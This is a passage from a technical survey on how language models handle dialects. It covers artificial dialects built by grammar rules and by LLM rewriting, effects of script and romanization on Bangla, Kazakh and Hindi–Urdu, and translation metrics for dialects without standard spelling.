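The number of possible changes is much larger when grammar is divided more finely. The Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE) lists 235 grammatical features that distinguish 75 varieties of English. Many concern endings or pronouns, but others, such as questions without inversion or passives formed with *give*, affect whole sentences.

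The omission probably matters most for Arabic. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge in *DialUp!* that Arabic varieties may differ in syntax and that their method does not model this. The results on Arabic are consistent with this. Arabic gained least from training on artificial dialects. In Srivastava and Chiang's Llama-2 experiment, scores on all three Arabic tasks were lower with sound noise than with unaltered text, though only the gap in finding names was clearly larger than the spread between training runs.

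Neither result isolates the effect of grammar, however. The Arabic in the translation tests is close to the standard, the noisers also do not cover Arabic prefixes and vocabulary, and word order matters little for identifying a topic. A direct test would add a few Arabic grammar changes to the training text, such as moving the question word to the end, and check whether the gain grows.

### A continuous scale for word order

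The claim that syntax has no smooth scale is easier to test. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, put word order on a continuous scale with the Mallows model, a formula from 1957 for drawing random orderings. The probability of an ordering $\pi$ depends on its distance from the original order $\pi_0$:

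$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\theta\, d(\pi, \pi_0)}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring words that restores the original order, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Unlike a higher noise rate, a higher $\theta$ means less reordering. A large positive value keeps nearly every word in place, 0 makes all orders equally likely, and a large negative value reverses the sentence.

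For example, the five words of "the robot paints the cat" have 120 possible orders. At $\theta = 1$, the original order has a probability of about 20%. The order "robot the paints cat the" is two swaps away and has a probability of 2.7%. Complete reversal takes ten swaps and happens about once in 110,000 draws. At $\theta = 0$, each order has a probability of 0.8%.

Mayer Martins and colleagues drew one ordering for each sentence length up to 80 words and applied it to every sentence of that length, so the result is consistent, like an artificial dialect. They did this to speeches from the European Parliament in ten languages and trained a small language model from scratch on 650,000 sentences of each variant. The models predicted the text worse as the order became more irregular, and did worst when it was fully irregular ($\theta = 0$). Reversing the sentences made little difference, only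 about 6% of the loss from fully irregular order. Languages with fairly free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were no more robust as a group than English or French. Vocabulary statistics explained the differences between languages better.

The Mallows model gives a smooth scale for word order, but the scale doesn't measure distance between dialects. Mallows reordering moves words by position and ignores grammar, so it separates "the" from "robot", which no English dialect does. Dialects change the order of particular words in particular constructions. For instance, some German dialects swap the last two verbs of a subordinate clause and leave the other words alone. Each language model in the experiment was also trained and tested on the same variant, so the experiment measured how easily a model learns a word order. Dialect speakers have a different problem, because the model they use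 learned another order.

A more realistic option is to change each documented feature of a dialect's grammar as a unit, with a set probability, much as the noisers do with endings.

### Grammar rules for English

*VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents 11 rules that turn Standard American English into an artificial form of African American Vernacular English. One rule drops forms of "to be", so that "We are better than before" becomes "We better than before". Another removes the possessive ending, as in "Rolanda bed". Three speakers of the dialect judged each of 2,556 altered sentences. For each rule checked, a majority accepted between 91% and 98% of the changes. Some of the speakers disliked the spelling *dey* for "there are", which the researchers took from the linguistic literature, and suggested *dey're*.

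VALUE also changed vocabulary, using 1,988 word pairs that the researchers extracted from tweets and filtered by hand. Most of the published examples are reasonable, such as *sista* for "sister", but the list also includes *def*, short for "definitely", as a replacement for "probably".

The successor project, *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), dropped vocabulary and greatly extended the grammar. It has rules for 189 of the 235 eWAVE features, covering 50 dialects of English. The table gives a few of these rules.

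| Area of grammar | Standard American English | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | I got it from the store. | I got from the store. |
| Tense and aspect | She has just sold the boat. | She's after selling the boat. |
| Mood | We could do that. | We might could do that. |
| Negation | I don't want any help. | I don't want no help. |
| Verbs | I bought rice for you. | I buy rice give you. |

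To create an artificial dialect, the program applies each feature that eWAVE lists for the dialect with a probability that depends on how common the feature is. The probability is 100% for features that are pervasive or obligatory, 60% for those that are neither pervasive nor rare, 30% for rare ones, and 0% for features that are absent or undocumented. A user can also set a higher or lower density.

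The rules depend on each word's grammatical role, so simple search and replace isn't enough. For example, "her" is an object in "give it to her" and a possessive in "her cart", and a dialect may change only one of them. Multi-VALUE therefore first runs a parser, a program that labels each word with its part of speech and its relation to other words.

One rule creates the *give* passive of Singapore English, turning "John was scolded by his boss" into "John give his boss scold".

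1. The parser marks "scolded" as a past participle and the main verb, "John" as its passive subject, and "by his boss" as the agent, the one who does the scolding. Without an agent, as in "John was scolded", the rule doesn't apply.
2. The program decides whether to make the change. eWAVE rates the construction as pervasive or obligatory in Singapore English, which means a probability of 100%. The construction is rare in the English of the Philippines and of Tristan da Cunha, so the probability there is 30%. It is 0% in all other dialects.
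3. The new sentence starts with the passive subject, "John".
4. The program adds "give".
5. It adds the agent without "by", giving "John give his boss".
6. It adds the main verb in its basic form, "scold".

A parsing error can make the output wrong. For example, if the parser mistook the river for the builder in "The house was built by the river", the rule would produce "The house give the river build".

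Ziems and colleagues had 72 speakers of ten dialects check about 19,000 sentence pairs, and reported results for 92 of the 189 rules. A majority of speakers accepted the output of 74 rules more than 95% of the time, and the lowest rate among the 92 was 81.8%. But small error rates add up when the rules make several changes to one sentence. If eight changes were each right 95% of the time, about 66% of sentences would be free of errors. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the altered questions in Chicano English but only 66.1% in Indian English, where the rules make more changes.

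The rules changed 85.4% of the questions in that test for Indian English and 21.6% for Chicano English. So grammatical differences are rare in some dialects, as Bafna and colleagues assumed, but affect most sentences in others.

### What grammar changes do to English models

Ziems and colleagues converted the English side of a standard news test into five dialects and translated it into four languages with two sizes of NLLB (2022). The table gives the BLEU scores for the smaller model, which has 615 million parameters.

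| Translation into | Standard American | Chicano | Appalachian | Urban African American | Indian | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39.6 | 37.8 | 34.3 | 30.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| Russian | 27.8 | 26.7 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| Chinese | 22.5 | 21.7 | 21.2 | 19.8 | 18.7 | 17.0 |
| Gujarati | 21.7 | 20.4 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 13.4 |

The score for translating Singapore English into German is 44% below the score for Standard American English, although the rules changed no vocabulary. The score of the larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, fell from 42.6 to 25.3, a drop of 41%. NLLB is now an old system, and there seem to be no results for a current model on this test.

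Part of the drop probably comes from information that the rules remove. "I bought rice for you" becomes "I buy rice give you", which no longer shows that the purchase is in the past. German requires a tense, and if the model uses the present, its translation is reasonable for the sentence it received but scores lower because the reference is in the past tense. The rules are supposed to preserve meaning, and a listener in Singapore would usually know the time from context, but an isolated test sentence may not provide any.

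Averaged over the five dialects, the smaller model lost 23.4% when translating into German and 12.5% when translating into Chinese. Ziems and colleagues suggest that losses are larger when the target language is more similar to English in structure. The German result fits this idea, but the 20.6% loss for Gujarati does not. Gujarati puts the verb at the end of the sentence and uses postpositions, while Chinese puts the verb before the object as English does, so Gujarati syntax is hardly closer to English than Chinese syntax is. The metric may explain some of the difference, since researchers usually compute BLEU for Chinese over characters, so a partly wrong word can still earn some credit.

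Grammar changes also hurt models on tasks with short questions. In the Spider test, a model turns an English question into a database query. The database and the correct query stay the same across dialects, so any drop in accuracy comes from the wording of the question. T5-3B, a 2019 model, got 71.7% of queries exactly right for questions in standard English, 62.9% for Indian English and 60.7% for Singapore English.

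On conversational questions about a text, the score of RoBERTa (2019) fell from 81.8 to 68.8 on Singapore English, a relative drop of 15.9%. Ziems and colleagues list the drop as 18.9%, apparently because they divide by the dialect score in that table. Examining the errors by hand, they found that dropping an auxiliary such as "did" sometimes led the model to answer a yes/no question with a noun phrase. An error in one answer could also affect the answers to later questions in the same conversation, even if those questions were unaltered.

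Training RoBERTa on questions that mixed the features of all the dialects raised its score on Singapore English from 68.8 to 78.5 and lowered its score on standard English by 1.2 points. Much of the gain may come from learning the particular rules that generated both the training and test questions, though some of it remained on Indian English questions that speakers had corrected.

### Grammar rules for German

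Artemova, Blaschke and Plank (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties*, did the same for German on a smaller scale. No catalogue like eWAVE exists for German dialect syntax, so they went through more than thirty linguistic works and wrote 18 rules. The rules cover both features common in colloquial German everywhere and features that occur only in certain regions.

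| Change | Standard German | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | *Kafkas Werke* ("Kafka's works") | *Kafka seine Werke* |
| Article before a name | *Franz Kafka* | *der Franz Kafka* |
| Order of names | *Franz Kafka* | *Kafka Franz* |
| Command with "do" | *räum auf* ("tidy up") | *tu aufräumen* |
| Double negation | *ich sehe kein Haus* ("I see no house") | *ich sehe kein Haus nicht* |

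Two native speakers rated 200 altered sentences for fluency from 1 to 5, averaging 3.92 and 4.63. They disagreed most about the rule that changes *kommen will* ("wants to come") to *will kommen* at the end of a clause, which one rated 1 on average and the other 5. The construction occurs only in certain regions. Neither speaker seems to have grown up with it, but the one who rated it highly knew it from the literature. A speaker's rating of a rule therefore depends partly on where the speaker comes from.

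Artemova and colleagues tested six multilingual BERT-type models, trained for the tasks only on English examples, on requests to voice assistants and travel services. On Standard German, the models recognized the intent of 76.4% of requests and reached an F1 score of 69.4 for slots (details such as times and names). With all 18 rules applied at once, intent recognition fell by 4.6 points and the slot score by 21.6.

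The rules that changed word order hurt slot recognition the most. When *Angela Merkel* became *Merkel Angela*, models often labeled the two words as two different people. Intent recognition declined less, probably because the words that show what a user wants were mostly still there.

The slot score fell so much largely because the models were trained only on English. When they had also learned the task from German examples, it fell by 6.3 points instead of 21.6. A German company would presumably train its system on German, so 6.3 points is the better estimate of the loss its users would experience. Even that may be too high for any one dialect, because no dialect has all 18 features.

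The losses in slot scores also overlapped. Each rule applied alone lowered the score by an average of 2.8 points, which would add up to about 50 points for all 18 rules.

### What the rules require and leave out

The parser runs before any rule applies, so it only has to handle the standard language, but many standard languages have no good parser. The German program also needed separate tools to inflect nouns and conjugate verbs.

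A documented grammar is harder to obtain, since it depends on decades of fieldwork. eWAVE condenses 175 publications by 87 linguists. Similar resources exist for the North Germanic languages, creoles and some languages of South America, but not for most dialect groups. These catalogues are also incomplete, because they contain only what linguists noticed often enough to record, mostly in interviews. The linguists' spelling of spoken dialect may not match how speakers write.

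Multi-VALUE leaves out some documented features because the standard sentence lacks the information needed to add them automatically. For example, some varieties of English have different pronouns for groups of two, three, and four or more people, but "they" in standard English doesn't indicate the size of the group.

Multi-VALUE also leaves out vocabulary, because Ziems and colleagues knew of no systematic rules that would cover it. Its artificial Singapore English sentences therefore have Singapore grammar and American words. The noisers have the opposite gap, so a researcher could run both programs on the same text. The grammar rules would have to run first, because they rely on a parser trained on standard English, which would struggle with the noisers' output.

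Grammar has fewer units to vary than sounds or words do, so the random choice of features matters more. If a program drew each of the 18 German features with a probability of 0.5, it would select nine on average, with a standard deviation of about two. Two dialects made at the same rate could differ a good deal, especially if only one included a change that affects almost every sentence. In this sense, Bafna and colleagues were right that grammar is hard to put on a smooth scale. Averaging over many artificial dialects would help, as it did for the classification tasks.

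### Dialect text written by language models

A language model can rewrite standard text in a dialect without a parser, and can change grammar and vocabulary together. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three example sentences from eWAVE for each dialect and asked it to rewrite the questions of 12 standard tests in African American Vernacular, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singapore English.

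Native speakers rated 120 randomly chosen rewrites on three scales from 1 to 7, for preserving the meaning, for fluency and for matching the formality of the original. The average ratings ranged from 6.02 to 6.62. Singapore English got the lowest ratings on all three scales.

Gupta and colleagues also report that their texts are better than Multi-VALUE's, but the evidence for this is weaker. Language models, not native speakers, compared the two versions, and in most tests they chose the GPT-4o version more than 90% of the time. One of the judges was GPT-4o, which may favour text like its own. The native speakers rated only the GPT-4o rewrites, so it isn't known how they would have rated the rule-based versions.

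In this comparison, Multi-VALUE often failed to convert a text at all. It converted every text into African American Vernacular English, but for the other four dialects it converted only 36–49% of the items in two reading tests and 11.6% of a set of programming tasks.

GPT-4o's Indian English was often nearly standard. Gupta and colleagues discarded rewrites with a BLEU score of at least 70 against the original, which removed more than half of the Indian English items in eight of the 12 tests but almost no Jamaican English items in most tests. Written Indian English may be that close to the American standard in such texts, or GPT-4o may have made too few changes. Either way, the filter keeps the items that differ most from the standard, so the remaining test is probably harder than ordinary text in the dialect.

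The rewriting also seems to have damaged some questions. In WSC, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, DeepSeek-V3 got about 88% right in standard English when reasoning step by step, but only 51–54% in each of the five dialects, about what it would get by guessing between two answers. On MultiRC, a reading test, the same model lost only 3–5 points. The model is unlikely to understand a dialect in one test but not in the other, so it is more likely that GPT-4o changed or dropped some of the pronouns that the WSC questions were about.

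*DialectLLM*, first released in January 2026 as MDial, has the most detailed record of speakers' opinions of artificial dialect text. The project recruited native speakers, including linguists, to rate how common each eWAVE feature of their dialect is today. Their ratings agreed with eWAVE's for only 34% of the features. The speakers described text that followed the eWAVE rules directly as exaggerated and often old-fashioned.

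Trans-EnV, an earlier project, used a language model to apply eWAVE rules to standard tests. Its Irish version of a question about a linen closet changed "Do you have any tips" to "Thou have any tips", and Irish annotators flagged "thou" as archaic. The *DialectLLM* version uses *ye* instead and calls the closet a *hot press*, a change of vocabulary that no grammar rule would make.

The *DialectLLM* pipeline keeps the probabilities of 100, 60, 30 and 0% but applies them to the annotators' own ratings. A language model then converts the vocabulary and spelling before applying the grammar rules one at a time, because models tend to fall back on standard grammar when given many rules at once.

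The researchers still had to correct many errors. In an earlier set of machine-written instructions, one example changed "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum". The rule was about tense, but the example also dropped "yesterday", and the model learned from it to delete expressions of time. Models also replaced "eggplant" with the British "aubergine" in Australian English, where "eggplant" is the normal word.

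In pairwise comparisons, native speakers of six dialects preferred the *DialectLLM* texts to those of Trans-EnV 98.8% of the time. A language model did the rewriting in both projects, so the comparison does not test whether models write better dialect than a parser-based program. It shows the value of having native speakers check the rules and of including vocabulary and spelling.

The annotators also thought that a chatbot should not use most of the dialect features its users do, and ruled out up to 90% of the eWAVE features, depending on the dialect. When speakers compared two versions of an answer, they preferred the one with the restricted set of features in 81% of cases and the one with the full set in 4%. Testing comprehension requires the full set, because users write that way, but a model trained to answer in dialect should use the restricted set.

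Rules still have an advantage for measuring which part of a dialect makes a model fail. A researcher can switch on the *give* passive alone and count the errors it causes, whereas a free rewrite by GPT-4o changes several things at once and leaves no record of them. *DialectLLM* tracks every change, but it needs a list of possible changes in advance. Language models have removed the need for a parser, but reliable results still require documentation of the dialect and people who speak it.

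## Differences in script and spelling

The noisers, the grammar rules and GPT-4o's rewrites keep a text in the script of its standard language, but related varieties often use different scripts. Turkish is written in Latin script and Kazakh mostly in Cyrillic. Hindi and Urdu speakers understand each other in conversation but write in different scripts. Many speakers of Bangla dialects type them in Latin letters on social media, although Bangla has its own script.

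### One word in two scripts

The word for "horse" is *at* in Turkish and *ат* in Kazakh. The two look almost identical, but computers store Latin and Cyrillic letters as different characters, so a model receives two sequences with nothing in common. A sound change leaves much more of a word the same. Crimean Tatar *açıqlama* ("announcement") shares seven of its eight letters with Turkish *açıklama*.

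In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) trained a single tokenizer on eight languages and calculated how many tokens each pair of languages shared. English and Spanish, which both use Latin letters, had a sizeable overlap. The pairs Russian and Polish, Hindi and Urdu, and Tamil and Malayalam had almost none. For example, Russian *каша* and Polish *kasza*, both words for porridge, share no token. When the Russian word is written in Latin letters as *kasha*, the two share the token *kas*.

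Two alphabets often correspond more regularly than two dialects do, and a short table can convert most Kazakh letters into Turkish ones. But GPT-5.1's failure with systematically swapped letters suggests that models cannot work out such a table themselves. They handle a second script well only if they have learned words in it.

The noisers cannot imitate a change of script, because the sound noiser always writes the new sound in the original script. Bafna and colleagues therefore used one script per language family when they tested training on artificial dialects. Their Turkic test languages, Azerbaijani, Crimean Tatar, Turkmen and Uzbek, were all written in Latin letters. The method doesn't support Turkic languages written in Cyrillic, such as Kazakh, Kyrgyz and Tatar. Bafna and colleagues leave transliteration (converting text from one script to another) to future work.

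### Bangla dialects in Latin letters

*5-DIALECTS-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed test of script in dialects. It contains 6,000 utterances in the Bangla dialects of Chittagong (1,900), Noakhali (1,500), Sylhet (1,200), Barisal (700) and Rangpur (700), mostly taken from YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. Native speakers checked the candidate utterances and rejected about a third. Each utterance appears in Bangla script and in Latin letters, with translations into Standard Bangla and English.

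Seven models translated about 600 utterances into English, including 100 in Standard Bangla. They translated each utterance once directly and once by following eight reasoning steps. The table gives the BLEU scores.

| Model | Direct, Bangla script | Direct, romanized | With steps, Bangla script | With steps, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4 | 40.1 | 38.2 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.4 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.8 |
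| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 26.9 | 33.6 | 33.2 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 31.9 | 21.1 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.2 | 7.8 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 6.4 |

In direct translation, Gemini's score fell by 14% on romanized text, and the scores of five other models fell by between 31% and 52%. Qwen's direct scores cannot be used to measure the effect of script, because 91.4% of its answers to text in Bangla script had an unusable format.

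Jawad and colleagues conclude that romanized input is consistently worse. They report that Bangla script also scored higher on COMET and chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts whole words, in every comparison. But with reasoning steps, five of the seven models scored higher on BLEU with romanized text. One of the steps was to write the sentence in Latin letters, so the models may have lost some accuracy when converting the Bangla script themselves.

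The researchers also fine-tuned the four smaller open models on 160 examples per dialect. This raised Mistral's score on Bangla script from 16.2 to 73.6, well above Gemini's 46.4. All four fine-tuned models scored exactly 12.0 BLEU points lower on romanized text than on Bangla script. In another test, which gave the models worked examples and asked whether an utterance expressed an opinion, all seven models scored exactly 2.0 points lower on romanized text. Separate measurements are unlikely to produce such identical gaps. The fine-tuned models' chrF++ scores on romanized text, between 27 and 37, also look far too low for translations with BLEU scores above 50. The romanized results in these two tests therefore need checking before anyone relies on them.

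### Why romanized text is harder

Jawad and colleagues conclude that models score lower on romanized Bangla mainly because romanization permanently destroys information. The romanization they used follows the convention of Avro, a popular Bangla typing tool, and merges several letters. For example, দিন ("day") and দীন ("poor") both become *din*. The researchers converted the romanized text back into Bangla script with fixed rules, which got 14–21% of the characters wrong. Gemini's chrF++ score was 62.1 on the original script, 57.8 on the romanized text and 55.6 on the text converted back.

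This seems to be only part of the explanation, because *din* is ambiguous in speech too. Speakers of modern Bangla pronounce the two words alike, and listeners use context to tell them apart. A letter-by-letter rule can't use context, but a model trained on Bangla might be able to.

The researchers also tried two other romanizations, ITRANS and ISO 15919. Both use capital letters or accents to keep distinctions that Avro drops. If lost information were the main problem, they should do less harm than Avro. Gemini lost 4.6 chrF++ points with Avro, 8.9 with ITRANS and 4.2 with ISO 15919. GPT-4o-mini lost 7.0, 21.7 and 20.1 points, and Mistral also lost far more with ITRANS and ISO 15919 than with Avro. Models probably do better with Avro because it resembles what people type.

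Llama-3.1 needs about 1.25 tokens per character for Bangla script and 0.40 for romanized text, so token counts do not explain the loss either. However, many of the romanized tokens may be pieces of other languages' words.

In *BhasaBodh*, Bhuiyan, Rahman and Masum (2025) got much better results with romanized text, but on a different task. Their data contain 980 sentences in each of the Chittagong and Sylhet dialects, with romanized versions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They fine-tuned two older translation models, mBART-50 and a 600-million-parameter NLLB, on seven tasks.

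| Task | mBART-50 (BLEU) | NLLB (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Romanized Bangla to Standard Bangla | 87.4 | 79.1 |
| Standard Bangla to Chittagong | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Standard Bangla to Sylhet | 69.0 | 65.5 |
| Romanized Bangla to romanized Chittagong | 59.2 | 51.1 |
| English to romanized Sylhet | 39.0 | 40.1 |

The score of 87.4 probably reflects how uniform the romanized text is. A single language model wrote all of it, whereas real users spell the same word in several ways. When two native speakers checked 20 samples, the model's Sylhet versions had a BLEU score of only 56.7 against theirs. Bhuiyan and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform spelling may have inflated the result. Their experiment also can't show how much a change of script lowers performance, because it never tests the same task in both scripts with everything else equal.

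### Converting the input into a familiar script

If a model knows a language in one script, the simplest remedy for input in another is to convert it. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this from health messages that mothers and caregivers in India sent through WhatsApp. The messages were in five Indian languages, Nepali and English, and the researchers did not separate dialects. Users wrote 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones in Latin letters.

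Models classified each message as describing an emergency, describing no emergency or giving too little information to tell. GPT-4o then converted the romanized messages into their native scripts or translated them into English, and two models classified them again. The table gives F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is.

| Input | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in native script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
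| Romanized messages | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanized messages, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Romanized messages, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |

Conversion removed almost the whole gap, so a model that could use context could still recover most of the information. Jawad and colleagues found the opposite with fixed rules. The native and romanized messages came from different people, so the gap may not be due to script alone, but Khullar and colleagues also found an average loss of 5.4 points on medical questions that differed only in script.

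The same method may work less well for dialects. A language model converting a Chittagong sentence could replace dialect words, sometimes wrongly, with standard ones that are more common in its training data. Khullar and colleagues did not test this, but the Bangla data could be used to test it directly, with GPT-4o or a newer model in place of the fixed rules.

A second option is to give the model both versions. Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre (2026), in *Scripts Through Time*, a survey of transliteration, describe a 2022 comparison of several such designs for translation. The best was a single model trained on several versions of each sentence, with a marker showing which script each version used. When translating, the model processes all $K$ versions separately and averages its log probabilities for the next word $y_t$:

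$$\text{score}(y_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(y_t \mid x^{(k)}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the sentence in version $k$. A word gets a high score only if it is reasonably likely given every version, so one misleading spelling does less harm. The method worked best in the Indic and Turkic families when one version used a script common in the family. However, the model has to run $K$ times for every sentence.

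Transliteration can also create false matches. Russian *магазин* means "shop", but in Latin letters it becomes *magazin*, which a model may confuse with "magazine". Chinese loses the most information because its characters carry meaning as well as sound. The characters for "ten", "city" and "to be" all become *shi* if the conversion leaves out tones.

### Pretraining on Latin letters or sounds

Another remedy is to put every language into one script before training. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of writing the same 21.7 billion words in eight languages: native spelling, romanized text and the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which has a symbol for each sound. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on each version, then fine-tuned them to recognize a user's intent, decide whether one sentence follows from another (inference), and write summaries. The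 table gives the F1 scores of the largest models, with about a billion parameters, on intent recognition and inference. "Late romanization" means that the model learned from native spelling and saw romanized text only during fine-tuning.

| Test | Native spelling | IPA | Romanized | Late romanization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, eight pretraining languages | 82.9 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 64.0 |
| Inference, eight pretraining languages | 79.7 | 81.2 | 81.6 | 70.4 |
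| Intent, four new languages | 61.4 | 67.5 | 70.4 | 57.5 |
| Inference, four new languages | 68.1 | 69.2 | 74.5 | 69.3 |

Romanized pretraining gave the best averages, including in summarization, and helped most with languages the model had not learned. For Bengali (Bangla), whose script was new to the model, the inference score rose from 66.2 to 75.6. It also rose for French, from 72.3 to 78.3, although French uses the same alphabet as English and Spanish. The benefit therefore does not come only from removing a script barrier.

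Zhang and colleagues report that the advantage of romanization grows with model size. This holds for inference in new languages, where the advantage rose from 1.6 points in the smallest model to 6.3 in the largest, but in the eight pretraining languages it shrank from 3.3 to 1.9 points. These results make it hard to predict the effect of romanization in a commercial model a hundred times larger.

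Late romanization hurt performance on languages that the model had already learned in their own script. With the English-only GPT-2 Large, however, it raised the average intent score over eight languages from 45.0 to 60.9, because GPT-2 had hardly learned the other scripts. Checking whether a model has learned the script can therefore help a practitioner decide whether to romanize. The Bangla results fit this pattern, since the tested models have learned Bangla script and did worse at direct translation without it.

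Studies of models' internal workings help to explain why knowledge in one script doesn't fully carry over to another. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that romanized and native text activate largely different units in Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models, even where the models translate both well. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) found some shared processing across scripts. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into the Hindi script, its middle layers first predicted the Latin pieces *ka*, *adu* and *va*. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for native and romanized versions of a sentence became less similar in later layers.

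Part of the benefit of a common script comes from familiar letters alone. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, trained small models on native spelling, IPA, romanized text and a cipher. The cipher shifted each romanized letter along the alphabet by a different number of places for each language, so that related words no longer looked alike. Romanized text was best in 11 of 12 settings. When the training languages were related but written in different scripts, models scored 76.7 at labelling parts of speech in new languages with native spelling, 87.7 with the cipher and 88.4 with romanized text. For finding names, the scores were 63.2, 67.7 and 71.5. Familiar letters therefore accounted for most of the gain in labelling parts of speech, but only about half of the gain in finding names, which also benefited from names looking alike across languages.

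IPA might seem ideal for dialects because it represents sounds directly, and it gave Hindi and Urdu by far their largest token overlap. Romanization produced less overlap, probably because Urdu spelling leaves out most short vowels. A letter-by-letter conversion of the Urdu word for "book" gives something like *ktab*, while the Hindi word becomes *kitaab*. Written Arabic dialects have the same problem.

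IPA is more exact than a model needs. Jung and colleagues point out that Spanish and English spell "hotel" the same way, but in IPA it becomes *otel* in Spanish and *howtel* in English. IPA also requires pronunciation rules for each language, which few dialects have, and errors in the rules end up in the training text.

Both conversions lose information that readers want. Romanization turns the Polish city name *Łódź* into *Lodz*, and a model trained only on romanized text can't write ordinary Hindi or Russian without a further conversion step, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. This matters little for translation from a dialect into English, but a chatbot has to answer in a script its users read.

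### Combining transliteration with artificial dialects

Nobody seems to have combined transliteration with artificial dialects yet, although they solve different parts of the same problem. In Latin letters, Kazakh *көргім келеді* ("I want to see") becomes *körgim keledi*. The stem *kör-* ("see") then differs from Turkish *gör-* only in having *k* instead of *g*, a change that the sound noiser makes. Transliteration would turn a difference in script into a difference in sound, which training on artificial dialects is meant to handle. The rest of the phrase would stay difficult, because *keledi* and Turkish *istiyorum* are different words.

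Researchers could convert the Kazakh input into Latin letters and pass it to a model trained on artificial dialects of Turkish, or they could write the artificial dialects in Cyrillic and train the model on those. The second method would let users enter their text unchanged, but the model would have to learn a new spelling for much of its Turkish vocabulary. Either experiment would need a comparison with transliteration alone, which might account for most of the gain. The gain would probably be small, since training on artificial dialects helped only a little even for Turkic languages written in Latin letters.

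### Many spellings of one word

Most dialects have no official spelling, so one dialect word can be spelled in many valid ways, whereas an artificial dialect gives each word only one spelling. Random character noise imitates this variation better, which may be one reason it did well in Srivastava and Chiang's classification tests.

Spelling variation also makes it hard to score translations into a dialect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with three Swiss German sentences.

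| | Sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | *Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde* | Six members of staff have been treated for injuries |
| B | *Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde* | The same |
| C | *Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde* | Six members of staff were punished because of injuries |

A differs from B in three of its seven words but from C in only one. Any metric that counts matching words will therefore rate C as closer to A.

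The researchers built a test from such triples. The metric scores each sentence against a reference, and it passes if the two correct sentences' scores, $s_A$ and $s_B$, are closer to each other than the lower of them is to the wrong sentence's score, $s_C$:

$$|s_A - s_B| < \min(s_A, s_B) - s_C$$

BLEU passed 13.5% of the time for the Bern dialect and 19.4% for Zurich. COMET-22 passed 24.3% of the time for Bern and 30.6% for Zurich, where it did better than the other existing neural metric that uses a reference. The chance level seems to be closer to 17% than to the 50% that Aepli and colleagues use. If a metric assigned scores at random, C would come last a third of the time, and in about half of those cases the gap between C and the next score would be larger than the gap between the other two. BLEU therefore performed at about chance, while COMET-22 did better than chance but still failed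 on more than two thirds of the triples.

The metrics were more useful for comparing whole systems, because errors on single sentences partly cancel out. Over ten translation systems per dialect, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.73 for Bern and 0.59 for Zurich, and COMET-22's was about 0.90 for both. The researchers also trained COMET's underlying language model on 500,000 Swiss German sentences and then retrained COMET, which raised the pass rate to 32.0% for Bern and 34.7% for Zurich. Adding random letter changes to COMET's training data helped less, and combining the two methods brought no further improvement.

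More recent work has mostly confirmed the problem. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (2025) cites an experiment in which copying the standard Korean sentence earned a high BLEU score as a translation into the Jeju dialect, and it proposes two extra scores for how well a translation matches the dialect. The Bangla study found the same effect when the task was to rewrite dialect as Standard Bangla. Copying the input unchanged scored 39.7 on chrF++, while Mistral-7B scored 36.7 even with worked examples.

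An evaluation metric could accept several spellings of a word if it had a dictionary of them. *Make Every Letter Count* (2025) describes how to build such dictionaries from ordinary dialect text and tests whether language models can judge which Bavarian spellings correspond to a German word. These dictionaries cannot be complete for a dialect whose writers keep inventing spellings.

Other researchers have used judges instead of word counts. *Vuyko Mistral* relied mainly on a language model to rate the meaning and dialect of its Hutsul translations, because its researchers had no opportunity for human evaluation. A language model that knows little Hutsul may judge it poorly. *LQM* (2026) is a scheme for marking translation errors by hand in seven Arabic varieties. Its researchers found that variable spelling makes it harder for human annotators to agree on exactly where an error begins and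 ends.

Translating from a dialect into English avoids most of these problems, because English has a standard spelling. Jawad and colleagues chose English as the target language partly for that reason. The translation experiments with artificial dialects also use English output, so spelling variation does not distort their scores. However, these experiments do not measure how well a model writes in a dialect.

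## Whether results on artificial dialects carry over to real ones

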